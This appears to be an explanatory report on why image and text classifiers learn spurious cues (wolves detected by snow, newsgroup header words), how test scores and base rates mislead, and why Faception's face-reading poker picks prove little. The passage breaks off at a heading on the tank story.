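# Why image classifiers can be right for the wrong reasons, and how training samples skew them

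## How an image classifier learns, and how it can be right for the wrong reason

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "wolf" or "dog", or "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Developers collect example images, attach the correct label to each, and run a training procedure that searches for a rule that reproduces those labels, so nobody has to write the rule by hand. This works very well, but the procedure finds whatever separates the classes in the collected images, which may have little to do with what the developers wanted the classifier to recognize. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that a classifier can label cows almost perfectly and then fail on a cow at the beach, because most of its example cows stood on grass.

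Grass is a spurious cue here, a feature that goes with the label in the collected images but not reliably where people will use the classifier. A learned rule that relies on such a cue is called a shortcut. A model whose correct answers come from a spurious cue is called a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do sums. As Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026) recount in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst worked out that the horse was responding to small changes in its handler's posture and expression.

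Classifiers also fail simply because the training images left something out. The two kinds of failure look alike from outside, since in both the classifier scores well and then makes unexpected mistakes, but a little arithmetic distinguishes them.

### Training and the held-out test

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A classifier is a formula that turns those numbers into a score for each label. Most current image classifiers are deep neural networks, whose formulas contain adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them.

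Training starts from arbitrary weights. The program computes scores for a batch of labelled images and measures the loss, which is how far the scores are from the correct labels. For every weight, it calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with further batches, and after many rounds it makes few errors on the training images.

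Nothing in that loop refers to fur or muzzles. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) describe developers as having in mind some function *f* that would give every picture its right label. Developers cannot write *f* down, so they accept an approximation that makes few errors on the examples. Infinitely many approximations fit any fixed set of examples perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which one the procedure finds.

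A good score on the training images proves little, because a model with enough weights can memorise them. To catch memorising, developers split the collection at random, train on one part, and report accuracy (the share of images labelled correctly) on the other, held-out part. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats the held-out score as a sort of contract that the classifier should do about as well, on average, on further images from the same distribution.

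Randomly splitting a collection of images into training and test sets copies the collection's regularities into both, so a good test score doesn't show that the classifier will work on images without them. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when shape and position were no longer linked, because it had learned the positions of the shapes.

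At least three rules sort the original pictures correctly: going by shape, going by position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three give the same answers on pictures with the same layout, so no test on such pictures can show which rule the classifier learned. A test set a hundred times larger would have produced the same score with a smaller margin of error.

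### Wolves, dogs and snow

The following example shows the same thing with numbers. The figures are invented, but the animals, wolves and huskies, come from a real experiment.

A developer collects 500 photographs of wolves and 500 of dogs. Snow lies on the ground in 475 of the wolf photographs and 25 of the dog photographs. One possible rule, the snow rule, is to answer "wolf" whenever there is snow and "dog" otherwise. It gets 475 wolves and 475 dogs right, which is 95% of the 1,000 photographs. Another, the shape rule, uses the animal's body and head. Some dogs look a lot like wolves, so the shape rule gets 90% right, and we assume it does equally well with and without snow.

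A held-out test set from the same collection has about the same proportions, so the snow rule scores five points higher on it than the shape rule. In a place where snow is equally common behind both animals, the shape rule still scores 90%, but the snow rule gets only half the photographs right, which is no better than chance.

On this collection, a classifier that uses only these two yes-or-no cues is most accurate if it follows the snow whenever they disagree, which amounts to the snow rule. For a dog-shaped animal standing in snow, the snow gives odds of 19 to 1 for a wolf (475 against 25), while the shape gives odds of only 9 to 1 for a dog. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, meaning that the best attainable score on the source requires the spurious cue.

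They distinguish it from a case that is harder to notice, in which the shape rule also scores 95%. The two rules would then have the same score on the held-out test, and details that nobody had thought about would determine which one the classifier learned. D'Amour and colleagues observed something like this in working systems. They repeated the same training, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the arbitrary starting weights, among other things. The resulting classifiers had matching held-out scores but behaved differently on specially designed tests.

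### Accuracy as a sum over subgroups

Sorting the photographs by animal and background gives four subgroups, and the two rules have a fixed accuracy in each.

| Subgroup | Share of the collection | Share where snow is equally common | Snow rule accuracy | Shape rule accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, snow | 47.5% | 25% | 100% | 90% |
| Wolf, no snow | 2.5% | 25% | 0% | 90% |
| Dog, snow | 2.5% | 25% | 0% | 90% |
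| Dog, no snow | 47.5% | 25% | 100% | 90% |

Overall accuracy is each subgroup's share times the accuracy in that subgroup, added up. With shares *r* and accuracies *a*:

A = r₁a₁ + r₂a₂ + … + rₙaₙ

For the snow rule, this gives 0.475 + 0 + 0 + 0.475 = 0.95 on the collection and 0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.50 with equal shares. The shape rule gives 0.90 whatever the shares. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use the same idea in *Change is Hard* to build a general account of such failures. They treat a dataset as a weighted mixture of subgroups whose weights may differ between training and use.

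The snow rule relies on a spurious cue, so its score changes with the mix of photographs, even though the rule and its accuracy in each of the four rows are the same in both places. Its overall accuracy always equals the share of photographs in which the background matches the animal. It beats the shape rule as long as that share stays above 90%. In a town full of sled dogs, visited by wolves in summer, the snow rule's accuracy could fall to 5%.

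Two other accuracy measures computed from the table do not depend on the mixture of subgroups. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the subgroup where the classifier does worst, is 0% for the snow rule and 90% for the shape rule. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines adjusted accuracy as the unweighted average of the subgroup accuracies, which equals overall accuracy on a test set with equal shares of each subgroup. Adjusted accuracy is 50% for the snow rule and 90% for the shape rule.

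Pan and colleagues argue that training images need not come in equal shares. In a simplified mathematical model with two cues of equal strength, perfectly balanced training data led to an adjusted accuracy of 92.1%. They compared this with a grid of over 117,000 mixtures, and the best tenth all reached about 91.8% or more. At least in this model, some substantially lopsided mixtures therefore work nearly as well for training as an even one.

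Subgroup figures are hard to use in practice because the informative subgroups are small. If the developer holds back 200 of the 1,000 photographs, about five will show a wolf without snow, and a single mistake will move that subgroup's figure by 20 percentage points. Research collections have the same problem. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark where the kind of bird mostly matches the background, Yang and colleagues report that the smallest subgroup has 56 of the 4,795 training images and the largest has 3,498. Someone also has to think of sorting the images by background.

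Now suppose every photograph in the collection was taken in daytime. Night photographs then have a share of zero, so the held-out score would be the same whether the shape rule was right about 90% of animals at night or 10%. If the rule is right about 60% of them, and a trail camera takes 30% of its pictures at night, the rule's accuracy in use is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60%, or 81%.

In the snow example, a developer could work out the fall to 50% in advance, at least roughly, by sorting the photographs, because the collection includes all four subgroups. The 81% accuracy at night can't be worked out this way, because neither the training nor the test images included any taken at night. This is a narrow sample, meaning training data that leaves out, or nearly leaves out, some of the people, places or conditions in the images the classifier will be used on. An outdated sample lacks things that appeared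 or became common after it was collected. If a new wolf-like breed of dog becomes popular after the developer has collected the photographs, they will contain no example of it, even if they were complete at the time.

Yang and colleagues make much the same distinction in terms of probabilities. They call a correlation spurious when, in the training data but not in the test data, an attribute appears far more often with a given label than it does overall. They put attributes with no training images in a separate category, attribute generalisation, and rare attributes in another. They add that real datasets often have several of these problems at once. The categories can also overlap. If all 500 wolves had stood in snow, the cue would have been stronger still, and the developer would have had no images of wolves without snow with which to measure the resulting errors.

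### AUC and base rates

Most classifiers return a score, such as 0.83 for "wolf", and somebody chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a yes. Accuracy depends on that threshold, so researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which does not need one. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

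A classifier that relies on a spurious cue can still have a high AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wolf scores higher than a randomly chosen dog, with ties counted as half. Suppose the snow rule gives every snowy photograph in the collection a score of 1 and every other photograph a 0. The wolf scores higher with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and the two tie with probability 0.095. The AUC is therefore 0.95, which is high in most fields. On photographs where snow is equally common behind both animals, the same rule has an AUC of 0.5.

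AUC also doesn't account for the base rate, which is how common a class is in the population being classified. The developer's collection was half wolves. Suppose the developer runs the shape rule on 10,000 photographs from a region where only 1% show wolves and the rest show dogs. It finds 90 of the 100 wolves but also reports a wolf in 990 of the 9,900 dog photographs. Only one in twelve of its 1,080 alarms is right, yet its accuracy is still 90% and its AUC is unchanged. A program that always answered "dog" would be 99% accurate. High accuracy on a half-and-half collection is therefore weak evidence that a positive answer is right where positives are rare, even when the classifier relies on nothing spurious.

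### Internal and external tests

All the held-out tests so far have been internal tests, in which the images came from the same sources as the training images. Such splits often carry the same spurious correlations as the training data. Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that average accuracy therefore tends to overstate how well a model will do elsewhere. An external test uses images from sources that supplied no training images. Any difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it is used on is a distribution shift, whether in the snow, the time of day, the camera or the base rate.

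External tests are much better evidence, but their results can be ambiguous. A fall in the score shows that something differed, but not what. A score that holds up is also hard to interpret, because the new images may contain the same cue as the old ones. Wildlife photographers everywhere like to photograph wolves in snow, for example, so a second archive may well have snow in its wolf pictures too. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), a paper on problems that many different rules solve equally well, points out that a model can do well on shifted data by accident and still fail unexpectedly later.

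A model's average score on external data can hide poor results on a subgroup, just as its internal average can. Models with higher internal scores often have higher external scores too, but *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern can be an artefact of averaging over very different images. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence than people have commonly assumed that harmful spurious cues are rare in practice. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that, in one comparison of chest X-ray models, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, though their average there looked fine. The researchers used a method designed to find groups of patients where this happens, so the 75%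 figure is not an estimate of what a typical hospital would see.

D'Amour and colleagues sort more targeted tests by what the tester changes. A stratified test scores subgroups separately, such as the wolves without snow. A shifted test uses new images chosen to differ in a particular way, such as photographs from a snowless region. A contrastive test alters one image at a time, for example by pasting the same wolf onto a lawn to see whether the classifier's answer changes. The contrastive test comes closest to showing what the classifier used, but the tester must already suspect what to alter.

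### When a cue counts as spurious

The statistical definition of a spurious correlation does not fully explain why a classifier should not rely on snow, as assumed above. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and the link is explained by coincidence or some third factor. Bell and Wang give an example of such a correlation that can still be useful. Bright nights coincide with large tides because both depend on the phase of the moon. Moonlight does not move the sea, but a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well, and would continue to do so.

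Machine-learning researchers seldom apply the causal definition. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on the subject and found 12 that did. The most common objection to a cue, made in 126 papers, was that it would not carry over to new data. Others were that the cue was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it caused harm (80), or that a human would not use it (53); a paper could make more than one of these objections. Formal definitions also differ. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, requires a spurious attribute to be non-predictive of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), another survey, argues that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, and defines spuriousness by relevance to the task instead of strength of correlation. Its example is a program that sorts pictures into landbirds and waterbirds. The water behind a bird is spurious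 if the task is to classify the bird by its own features, but if the task is to classify by habitat, the water is relevant and the bird's features are not.

That survey also separates cues that hold in the world from those that hold only in the image collection. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so the link between bird and background is real, whereas a photographer's signature might just happen to appear only on the waterbird pictures. Collecting a more representative sample would remove the link to the signature but not the link to water.

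This report calls a feature spurious if it goes with the label in the collection but not reliably where the classifier will be used. This definition reflects the most common complaint about spurious features, that they fail on new data. Bell and Wang fairly object that researchers rarely say which new data they mean, and that every feature would be spurious if it had to hold under every conceivable condition. Specifying where the classifier will be used resolves this problem. Snow is legitimate evidence of a wolf for a fixed camera in a valley that wolves enter only in winter, and a ranger would reasonably use it to identify a blurred shape there, but it is spurious for a phone app used all over the world.

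People rely on context all the time. Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognise objects faster in expected surroundings, but that their recognition suffers far less than a neural network's when those surroundings are missing. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for this kind of failure, says that relying on context becomes harmful when a contextual cue alone is enough to trigger the label, even if the object isn't in the picture. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that could describe an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

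D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin cancer classifier that shows why a cue has to be judged by where the classifier will be used. The classifier relied strongly on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. In the archive, the ink was good evidence, possibly better than anything else in the photograph, since the doctor may have known things about the patient that the picture did not show. But the classifier was meant to help in reaching that judgment, before anyone had drawn the ink.

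## What two correct picks at a poker tournament prove

Faception, a Tel Aviv company founded in 2014, sells software that it says can read a person's character from a photograph of their face. In May 2016 the *Washington Post* reported that Faception had compared photographs of a poker tournament's 50 amateur entrants with a database of professional players and named four as the likely best. Two of the four were among the three finalists. ISRAEL21c's *Terrorist or criminal?* retold the story and said the software had "proved fairly accurate".

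This is Faception's own account of its result. A startup that shared investors with Faception organised the tournament, and Digital Trends' *Are you a terrorist, an academic, or a poker player?* describes the two firms as affiliated. The article also reports that Faception analysed the photographs before the tournament, but there is no record of an outsider having the four names before play began.

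Poker was a sideline for Faception, which advertised classifiers for extroverts, geniuses, paedophiles and terrorists, and said it had signed a contract with an unnamed homeland security agency. Outsiders could not watch the software being used to find terrorists, so the tournament was the closest thing to a public demonstration.

### What the software may have picked up

Shai Gilboa, Faception's chief executive, told the *Post*, "Our personality is determined by our DNA and reflected in our face." On its website, quoted in Improbable Research's *The facial of technology* (2016), the company based this claim on the observations that genes affect personality and that the face reflects a person's DNA. It added that people in China had studied the "mapping of the face" for thousands of years.

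The conclusion doesn't follow even if both observations are true. Genes also affect blood group and eye colour, but you can infer almost nothing about someone's eye colour from their blood group, because different genes are involved. You could infer character from a face only if the same genes shaped both or something else linked them. Popular Science objected that nobody knows whether the genes behind appearance have anything to do with those behind behaviour. The philosopher Gentzel, in a later analysis of the company, cites a review by Re and Rule that lists some possible links. Testosterone, for example, affects both the shape of the face and traits such as dominance. But Re and Rule call the known correlations minor to moderate, which is much weaker than Gilboa's word "determined" implies.

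Practical Ethics' *Hide your face?*, a blog post from Oxford, calls the company's inference "obvious nonsense" but concedes that a learning program can find a pattern in the pictures whatever its makers believe about genes. That pattern may not be the one they claim, however. Speaking to the *Post*, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, made this objection using the example of a colleague's wolf detector that had actually learned to detect snow. Face-reading software might similarly rely on something like a beard, he said, according to ABA Journal's *Company claims its technology can pick out criminals by facial analysis*.

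Photographs of professional poker players may well show them at a card table, under casino lighting, perhaps in a cap and sunglasses. Professionals probably also differ from the general public in age and sex. A classifier trained to separate their photographs from others could learn any of these differences. It would then favour an amateur photographed in a casino over one who sent in a holiday photo. The first amateur has probably played more poker, so the pick might be good even though the classifier inferred nothing from the face.

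Techdirt's *Israeli Company Claims Its Software Can Look At Your Face* (2016) pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether Faception's software worked this way, because the company kept its method secret. The article then flatly rejected the claim about terrorists. That conclusion seems likely to be right, but the company's secrecy alone can't establish it.

### How often guessing would do as well

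Suppose the software drew its four names at random. Fifty players can form 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 sets of three finalists, and with random picks we can treat them all as equally likely. There are 6 ways to choose two of the four picks and 46 ways to choose a third finalist from the players the software did not name, so 6 × 46 = 276 sets contain exactly two picks. Another 4 sets contain three picks. So 280 of the 19,600 sets give a result at least as good as Faception's, a chance of 1 in 70, or about 1.4%.

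That probability is low enough to call for an explanation. But it is the chance of such a result if the software was guessing, which people easily mistake for the chance that the software was guessing. The second chance also depends on how likely it was, before the tournament, that software of this kind works at all.

Suppose 1,000 companies make claims like Faception's. Ten have software that picks two finalists half the time, and the other 990 are guessing. After one tournament each, about five of the companies with working software and 14 of the guessers would have picked two finalists. Nearly three quarters of these successes would be luck, even though each guesser had only a 1.4% chance of succeeding.

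Alexander Todorov, a Princeton psychologist who has studied how people perceive faces, told the *Post* that the evidence for accuracy in reading them "is extremely weak". Anyone who agrees with him should assume that very few of the imaginary thousand companies are good, and want much more evidence than one tournament before changing their mind. Domingos was a little less dismissive. He said he would advise anybody planning such a company to do something more promising, but that machine learning did bring "lots of surprises".

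### Results that nobody reports

The figure of 1 in 70 applies to a single trial. If a company runs ten such trials by guesswork and tells the press only about the best one, the chance that it has at least one success to report is

1 − (69/70)¹⁰ ≈ 13%

With 49 trials the chance is slightly better than even. Nothing suggests that Faception ran other trials without reporting them, but no public record rules it out. This kind of selection can happen without dishonesty, because a startup whose demonstration fails has no story to offer a newspaper, and readers mostly hear about those whose demonstrations succeed.

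Testing many traits has the same effect as entering many tournaments. McGill Office for Science and Society's *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense* warns that a program tested on 18 personality factors with small enough sets of photographs will beat the average on a couple of them by luck. Suppose a researcher counts a classifier as successful if guessing would match its score only one time in 20. Then 18 useless classifiers, tested independently, have a 60% chance of producing at least one success. Faception's software sorted faces by 15 parameters, according to ISRAEL21c.

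The company could also have counted success in other ways. Naming the tournament's winner among the four picks would have made a good story too, and a guesser has an 8% chance of doing that. Two of the four reaching a final table of nine might also have been worth a press release, and a guesser has about a 14% chance of that. Nobody knows whether Faception would have publicized either result. But unless someone writes down beforehand what will count as success, the relevant probability is that of getting any result worth publicizing, which is higher than 1.4%.

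The wording of a result can also make it sound better than it is. It is correct that the software found two of the three finalists, but this omits that it named four people and was wrong about two. The number of picks matters because a list of all 50 entrants would have included all three finalists.

Ordinary accuracy would have made the software look even better. If we treat its four picks as labeling all 50 players either finalists or non-finalists, it made three mistakes, two wrong picks and one missed finalist, and got 47 labels right, or 94%. A program that named nobody would have scored the same. A random guesser gets all four picks wrong 77% of the time, and even that result has an accuracy of 86%.

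### A cue that only narrows the field

The software could also do better than guessing without reading character. Suppose that age, dress or a casino in the photo's background distinguishes 20 of the 50 players, and that all three finalists come from these 20 because the cue correlates with experience. The software has learned only the cue, so it picks four of the 20 at random. There are 1,140 possible sets of finalists, and 100 of them contain at least two of the picks (6 × 16 = 96 with exactly two, and 4 with three).

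| Picks among the three finalists | Random picks from all 50 players | Random picks from the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 49.1% |
| One | 21.1% | 42.1% |
| Two | 1.4% | 8.4% |
| Three | 0.02% | 0.4% |

The chance of two or more correct picks rises from 1.4% to 8.8%, about six times as high. In this example, the tournament provides some evidence that the software had detected something. But it is no better evidence for character than for casino backgrounds, because a program that arrived at the same 20 players by detecting patience or nerve in their faces, and then chose among them at random, would have the same 8.8% chance.

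More tournaments of the same kind could rule out luck, but they would not help with this, because both programs would keep getting equally good results. Similarly, in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, no one could tell from the stars and moons whether a network was using shape or position as long as the two stayed linked.

### Eighty per cent accuracy and rare people

Gilboa also claimed 80% accuracy for certain traits. An accuracy figure means little without a description of the test, and it was unclear what this one measured. Popular Science took it to mean that one in five people the software tagged as terrorists would be innocent. The Christian Science Monitor's *The ugliest side of facial recognition technology* took it to mean that the software would wrongly brand 20 out of every 100 people it scanned, rather than 20 out of every 100 it flagged.

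Suppose the software scans a million people, ten of whom are terrorists, and classifies 80% of each group correctly. It flags eight of the terrorists and 20% of the other 999,990 people, which is 199,998. Only about one in 25,000 of the people flagged is a terrorist. The Monitor's reading fits this case, since about 20 in every 100 people scanned are wrongly flagged. Popular Science's reading would be correct only if half of the people scanned were terrorists.

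Even a far better detector would flag mostly innocent people. Practical Ethics describes a hypothetical one that catches every terrorist and wrongly flags only 1% of innocent people. It generously assumes that 100 terrorists were behind each of the 13,463 attacks in 2014, or about two in every 10,000 people. The detector would then flag about 50 innocent people for every terrorist. In the example of a million people, software that found eight terrorists could wrongly flag only eight of the 999,990 others if half its alarms were to be right.

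A smaller crowd would not solve the problem. Gentzel describes a case study from Faception's website in which someone commits a murder at an event, and the police run pictures of everyone who attended through the software to get a list of potential murderers. If there were 500 attendees and one murderer, software that correctly classified 80% of murderers and 80% of innocent people would put about 100 innocent people on the list and miss the murderer one time in five.

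Faception cited other results too. Gilboa said that the software had classified nine of the 11 attackers in Paris in November 2015 as potential terrorists, and Gentzel reports that it identified 25 of 27 poker players in a database of images. Both figures are hit rates, meaning the share of the people being looked for that the software found. Software that flagged everybody would have found all 11 attackers and all 27 players, so judging a hit rate requires knowing how many other people the software flagged.

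One also needs to know where the pictures came from. Practical Ethics asks how anyone would assemble a good set of terrorists' faces and a matching set of non-terrorists' faces. If one ethnic group is overrepresented among the terrorists, the company may end up selling an ethnicity detector as a terrorist detector. It also asks whether a collection of paedophiles' faces would consist of police custody photographs, in which case the software could simply learn to recognise custody photographs. Academic studies that predict traits from faces have the same problem.

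### What a proper test would need

Testing Faception's poker claim properly would not be very hard. The company would give an independent person its picks before play began, along with its definition of success and the number of tournaments the test would cover. That would deal with selective reporting, since the failures would be recorded along with the successes.

The test would need many tournaments because luck strongly affects both the software's picks and the players' results in a single one. In a tournament of 50 players, four random picks include 0.24 of the three finalists on average. Over 20 tournaments, the expected total is about five finalists, and chance would typically move it by about two in either direction. If the software could narrow each field to 20 players who included all three finalists, and picked four of them at random, it would average 12 over the same 20 tournaments.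 It would be very hard to attribute that total to luck, but not two correct picks in a single tournament.

Poker can test some other claims much faster than this. Sify reports that during the 2026 World Series of Poker, ESPN used a tool that estimates a player's hand from facial expression, posture, blinking and chip handling. Professional players doubt that it works. But the tool concerns what a player is doing at the moment, so its estimate can be checked against the cards in each new hand. Faception's claim is about lasting character, so one tournament gives just one set of results.

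Even if the software beat chance, the organisers would not know what information it had used. They would therefore need a second list of picks, made by someone who knows only each entrant's age and playing experience. If that list also includes 12 finalists over the 20 tournaments, the software may only be guessing age and experience from photographs. A stricter test would compare players of the same age with similar records and check whether the software could still predict which of them would do better.

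Finally, the organisers would have to take the photographs themselves, with the same camera, distance, lighting and plain background, and no clothing in view. The professionals' pictures in the training database would need the same treatment, or the software could still learn to recognise the casino instead of the face. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* explains that controlling the obvious factors is not enough, because camera distance, a slight head tilt or a subtle expression also changes the measurement of supposedly stable features.

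Photographing each player twice, once with a neutral face and once smiling, would help. Character does not change in the minute between two photographs, so the score should not change much either. The McGill article's writer tried this on a free face-reading app from another maker. When his expression was neutral, the app classed him as a bear with a "choleric-melancholic" temperament. When he smiled, in the same clothes and against the same background, it classed him as a horse with a "sanguine-phlegmatic" temperament.

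No independent test of Faception's software appears to have been published. Practical Ethics predicted this, arguing that companies selling lie detection and similar products to police and military customers seldom allow such tests, and that the customers buy anyway. Startupim's *Faception*, an entry in a startup directory, still lists the company, with $625,000 raised over two funding rounds and a newest press item from March 2019. Popular Science reported, on the company's word, that the homeland security contract was worth $750,000. Gentzel writes that the United States government uses such software, but the evidence in the case study is the company's claim about an agency it never named.

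## Wolves in the snow and tanks in the forest

In The Washington Post's *Terrorist or pedophile?* (2016), the article about Faception's poker picks, Pedro Domingos describes a colleague's program that distinguished dogs from wolves with almost 100% accuracy in tests. The program had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of every wolf photograph and none of the dog photographs. The article does not give the colleague's name or the number of photographs.

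The closest published match comes from Domingos's own university. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies. We can only infer that Domingos meant this classifier. The university, year, animals and snow all match, but neither account mentions the other. Ribeiro and colleagues also report no accuracy close to 100%, and they were not surprised by the snow because they had deliberately built it into the training data.

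### A classifier made bad on purpose

Ribeiro and colleagues picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They fed each photograph to Google's Inception network, a model pretrained on a very large general collection of images that others can reuse for particular tasks. They then fitted a logistic regression to the numbers that one of the network's first layers produced. A logistic regression multiplies each number by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

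The early layers of such a network mostly detect edges, colours and textures in small patches, so the classifier had plenty of information about white ground and rather little about the shape of a muzzle. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. It would presumably have labelled a husky on pale sand a wolf.

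The experimenters wanted to find out whether people would notice. They showed 27 graduate students, who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of them correct. The two errors they included were a wolf without snow, which the classifier called a husky, and a husky in snow, which it called a wolf. They asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart.

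Ten of the 27 trained students trusted the classifier. Only twelve mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using, and all twelve suggested other patterns too. The ten photographs were enough to work out the answer, because the presence or absence of snow matched the classifier's prediction every time, including both times it was wrong.

### How LIME explains a prediction

The students then saw the same ten photographs with explanations from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method the same paper introduced. LIME has to run the classifier on new pictures but does not need access to its weights.

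LIME first divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies of the photograph, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and runs the classifier on every copy to get its score for "wolf". It then looks for a simple formula that predicts those scores from which patches are visible:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here *z*₁ is 1 if the first patch is visible and 0 if it is grey, and *w*₁ is the weight of that patch. LIME chooses the weights that make the following sum over all the copies as small as possible:

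Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

In this sum, *f*(*z*) is the classifier's real score for a copy, so the squared term is the error of the simple formula. The weight π(*z*) = exp(−D²/σ²) is larger for copies closer to the original photograph. Here *D* is the copy's distance from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. The simple formula only has to match the classifier near this one photograph, which is why the name includes the word "local".

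A small invented example has only three patches.

| Visible patches | Classifier's score for "wolf" |
|---|---|
| Snow, head and body | 0.90 |
| Head and body | 0.10 |
| Snow and body | 0.85 |
| Snow and head | 0.85 |
| Snow only | 0.80 |

A weight of 0.80 for the snow and 0.05 each for the head and body reproduces all five scores exactly. LIME would then display the snow and grey out the rest of the picture. A real photograph has many more patches and the fit is never this exact, so LIME also limits how many patches can have a weight. Ribeiro and colleagues used a limit of ten to illustrate the method on another photograph. LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception network.

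The formula is too simple to describe some classifiers well. Suppose a classifier answers "wolf" if it detects either snow or a wolf's head. When both are present, hiding just one doesn't change the answer, and a weighted sum describes that rule badly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that some classifiers may have no faithful explanation of this kind. They add that patches can't express every cue, and give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". No particular patch explains that label because the whole picture is sepia.

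"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested whether its explanations match what a classifier uses. The test used text classifiers trained on book and DVD reviews, which were simple enough that the words affecting each prediction were known. On average, LIME found more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence for text, but less direct evidence for photographs. LIME's pictures are a kind of heatmap, which shows the parts of an image that some method identifies as contributing most to a classifier's output. Other kinds of heatmap have their own failings.

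### What the students' answers establish

After seeing the explanations, only three of the 27 students still trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow or background. Three independent evaluators read each student's reasoning and decided by majority whether it mentioned either one.

The drop in trust is unlikely to be luck. At least seven students must have stopped trusting the classifier. If exactly seven changed their minds, and each was equally likely to change in either direction, the chance of all seven moving towards distrust would be 1 in 128. But the same students answered the same questions twice, and there was no comparison group that looked again without seeing explanations. So some of the 13 extra mentions of snow might have come from taking a second look, or from wondering why the experimenters were repeating their questions.

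The students also saw only a bad classifier. If LIME's pictures made people suspicious of every classifier, trust would have fallen in the same way. To rule that out, some students would have had to see explanations of a classifier that based its predictions on the animals.

Because Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained their classifier to rely on snow, they could count how many students identified the real cue. With an ordinary classifier, nobody has a list of the real cues to check guesses against. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce a snow detector, that people with some expertise can overlook this, and that pictures of the relevant patches probably help them notice it.

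The wolf experiment can't establish how common such classifiers are. The experimenters chose a very small set of pictures in which snow predicted the label perfectly, and they chose features that suited the shortcut. Finding out how common the fault is would require testing a sample of classifiers in use. The result also doesn't show that people would do as well with a less familiar cue. Anyone can recognise a highlighted patch of snow, but a highlighted corner of an X-ray might mean nothing to most people.

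Retellings soon left out that the failure was deliberate. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the essayist Gwern Branwen points to a 2017 article that cited the Ribeiro paper but described a network that had learned the wrong thing by accident. Branwen joked that in another 25 years students might hear about ecologists who had trained a network to count wolves.

### A better test score and a worse classifier

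Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a failure that they did not stage, this time with text instead of images. They trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using 20 Newsgroups, a standard research collection of posts to internet discussion groups. The classifier labelled 94.0% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion and mostly come from message headers.

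"Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. If the two classes were the same size, a rule that answered "atheism" whenever it found that word and "Christianity" otherwise would be right about 72% of the time.

They compared this classifier with a second one, trained after someone removed by hand many of the features that would not carry over to other texts. They collected 819 web pages about each subject for an external test.

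| Training data | Held-out newsgroup posts | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by the held-out score would have picked the worse classifier for the web pages. On those pages, the original classifier did only slightly better than guessing, which gives 50%. The headers may not account for its whole drop in accuracy, because web pages also differ from newsgroup posts in style and content, and the cleaned classifier's accuracy also fell, by almost 20 points. But both classifiers were tested on the same pages, so it is hard to attribute the reversal in their ranking to the pages alone.

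This example is more informative about real practice than the wolf example, because nobody had arranged the collection to mislead a classifier, and Ribeiro and colleagues say that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this task that would not generalise. The experiment with human subjects was also better, because it gave them a good classifier to compare with the bad one. The subjects, hired online, were not experts in machine learning, but after reading explanations from both classifiers they were generally good at choosing the one that did better on the web pages.

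In a further experiment, people like these marked words they thought the bad classifier should ignore. After three rounds, which took an average of 3.6 minutes each, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages, which none of the participants had seen.

### The story of the tanks

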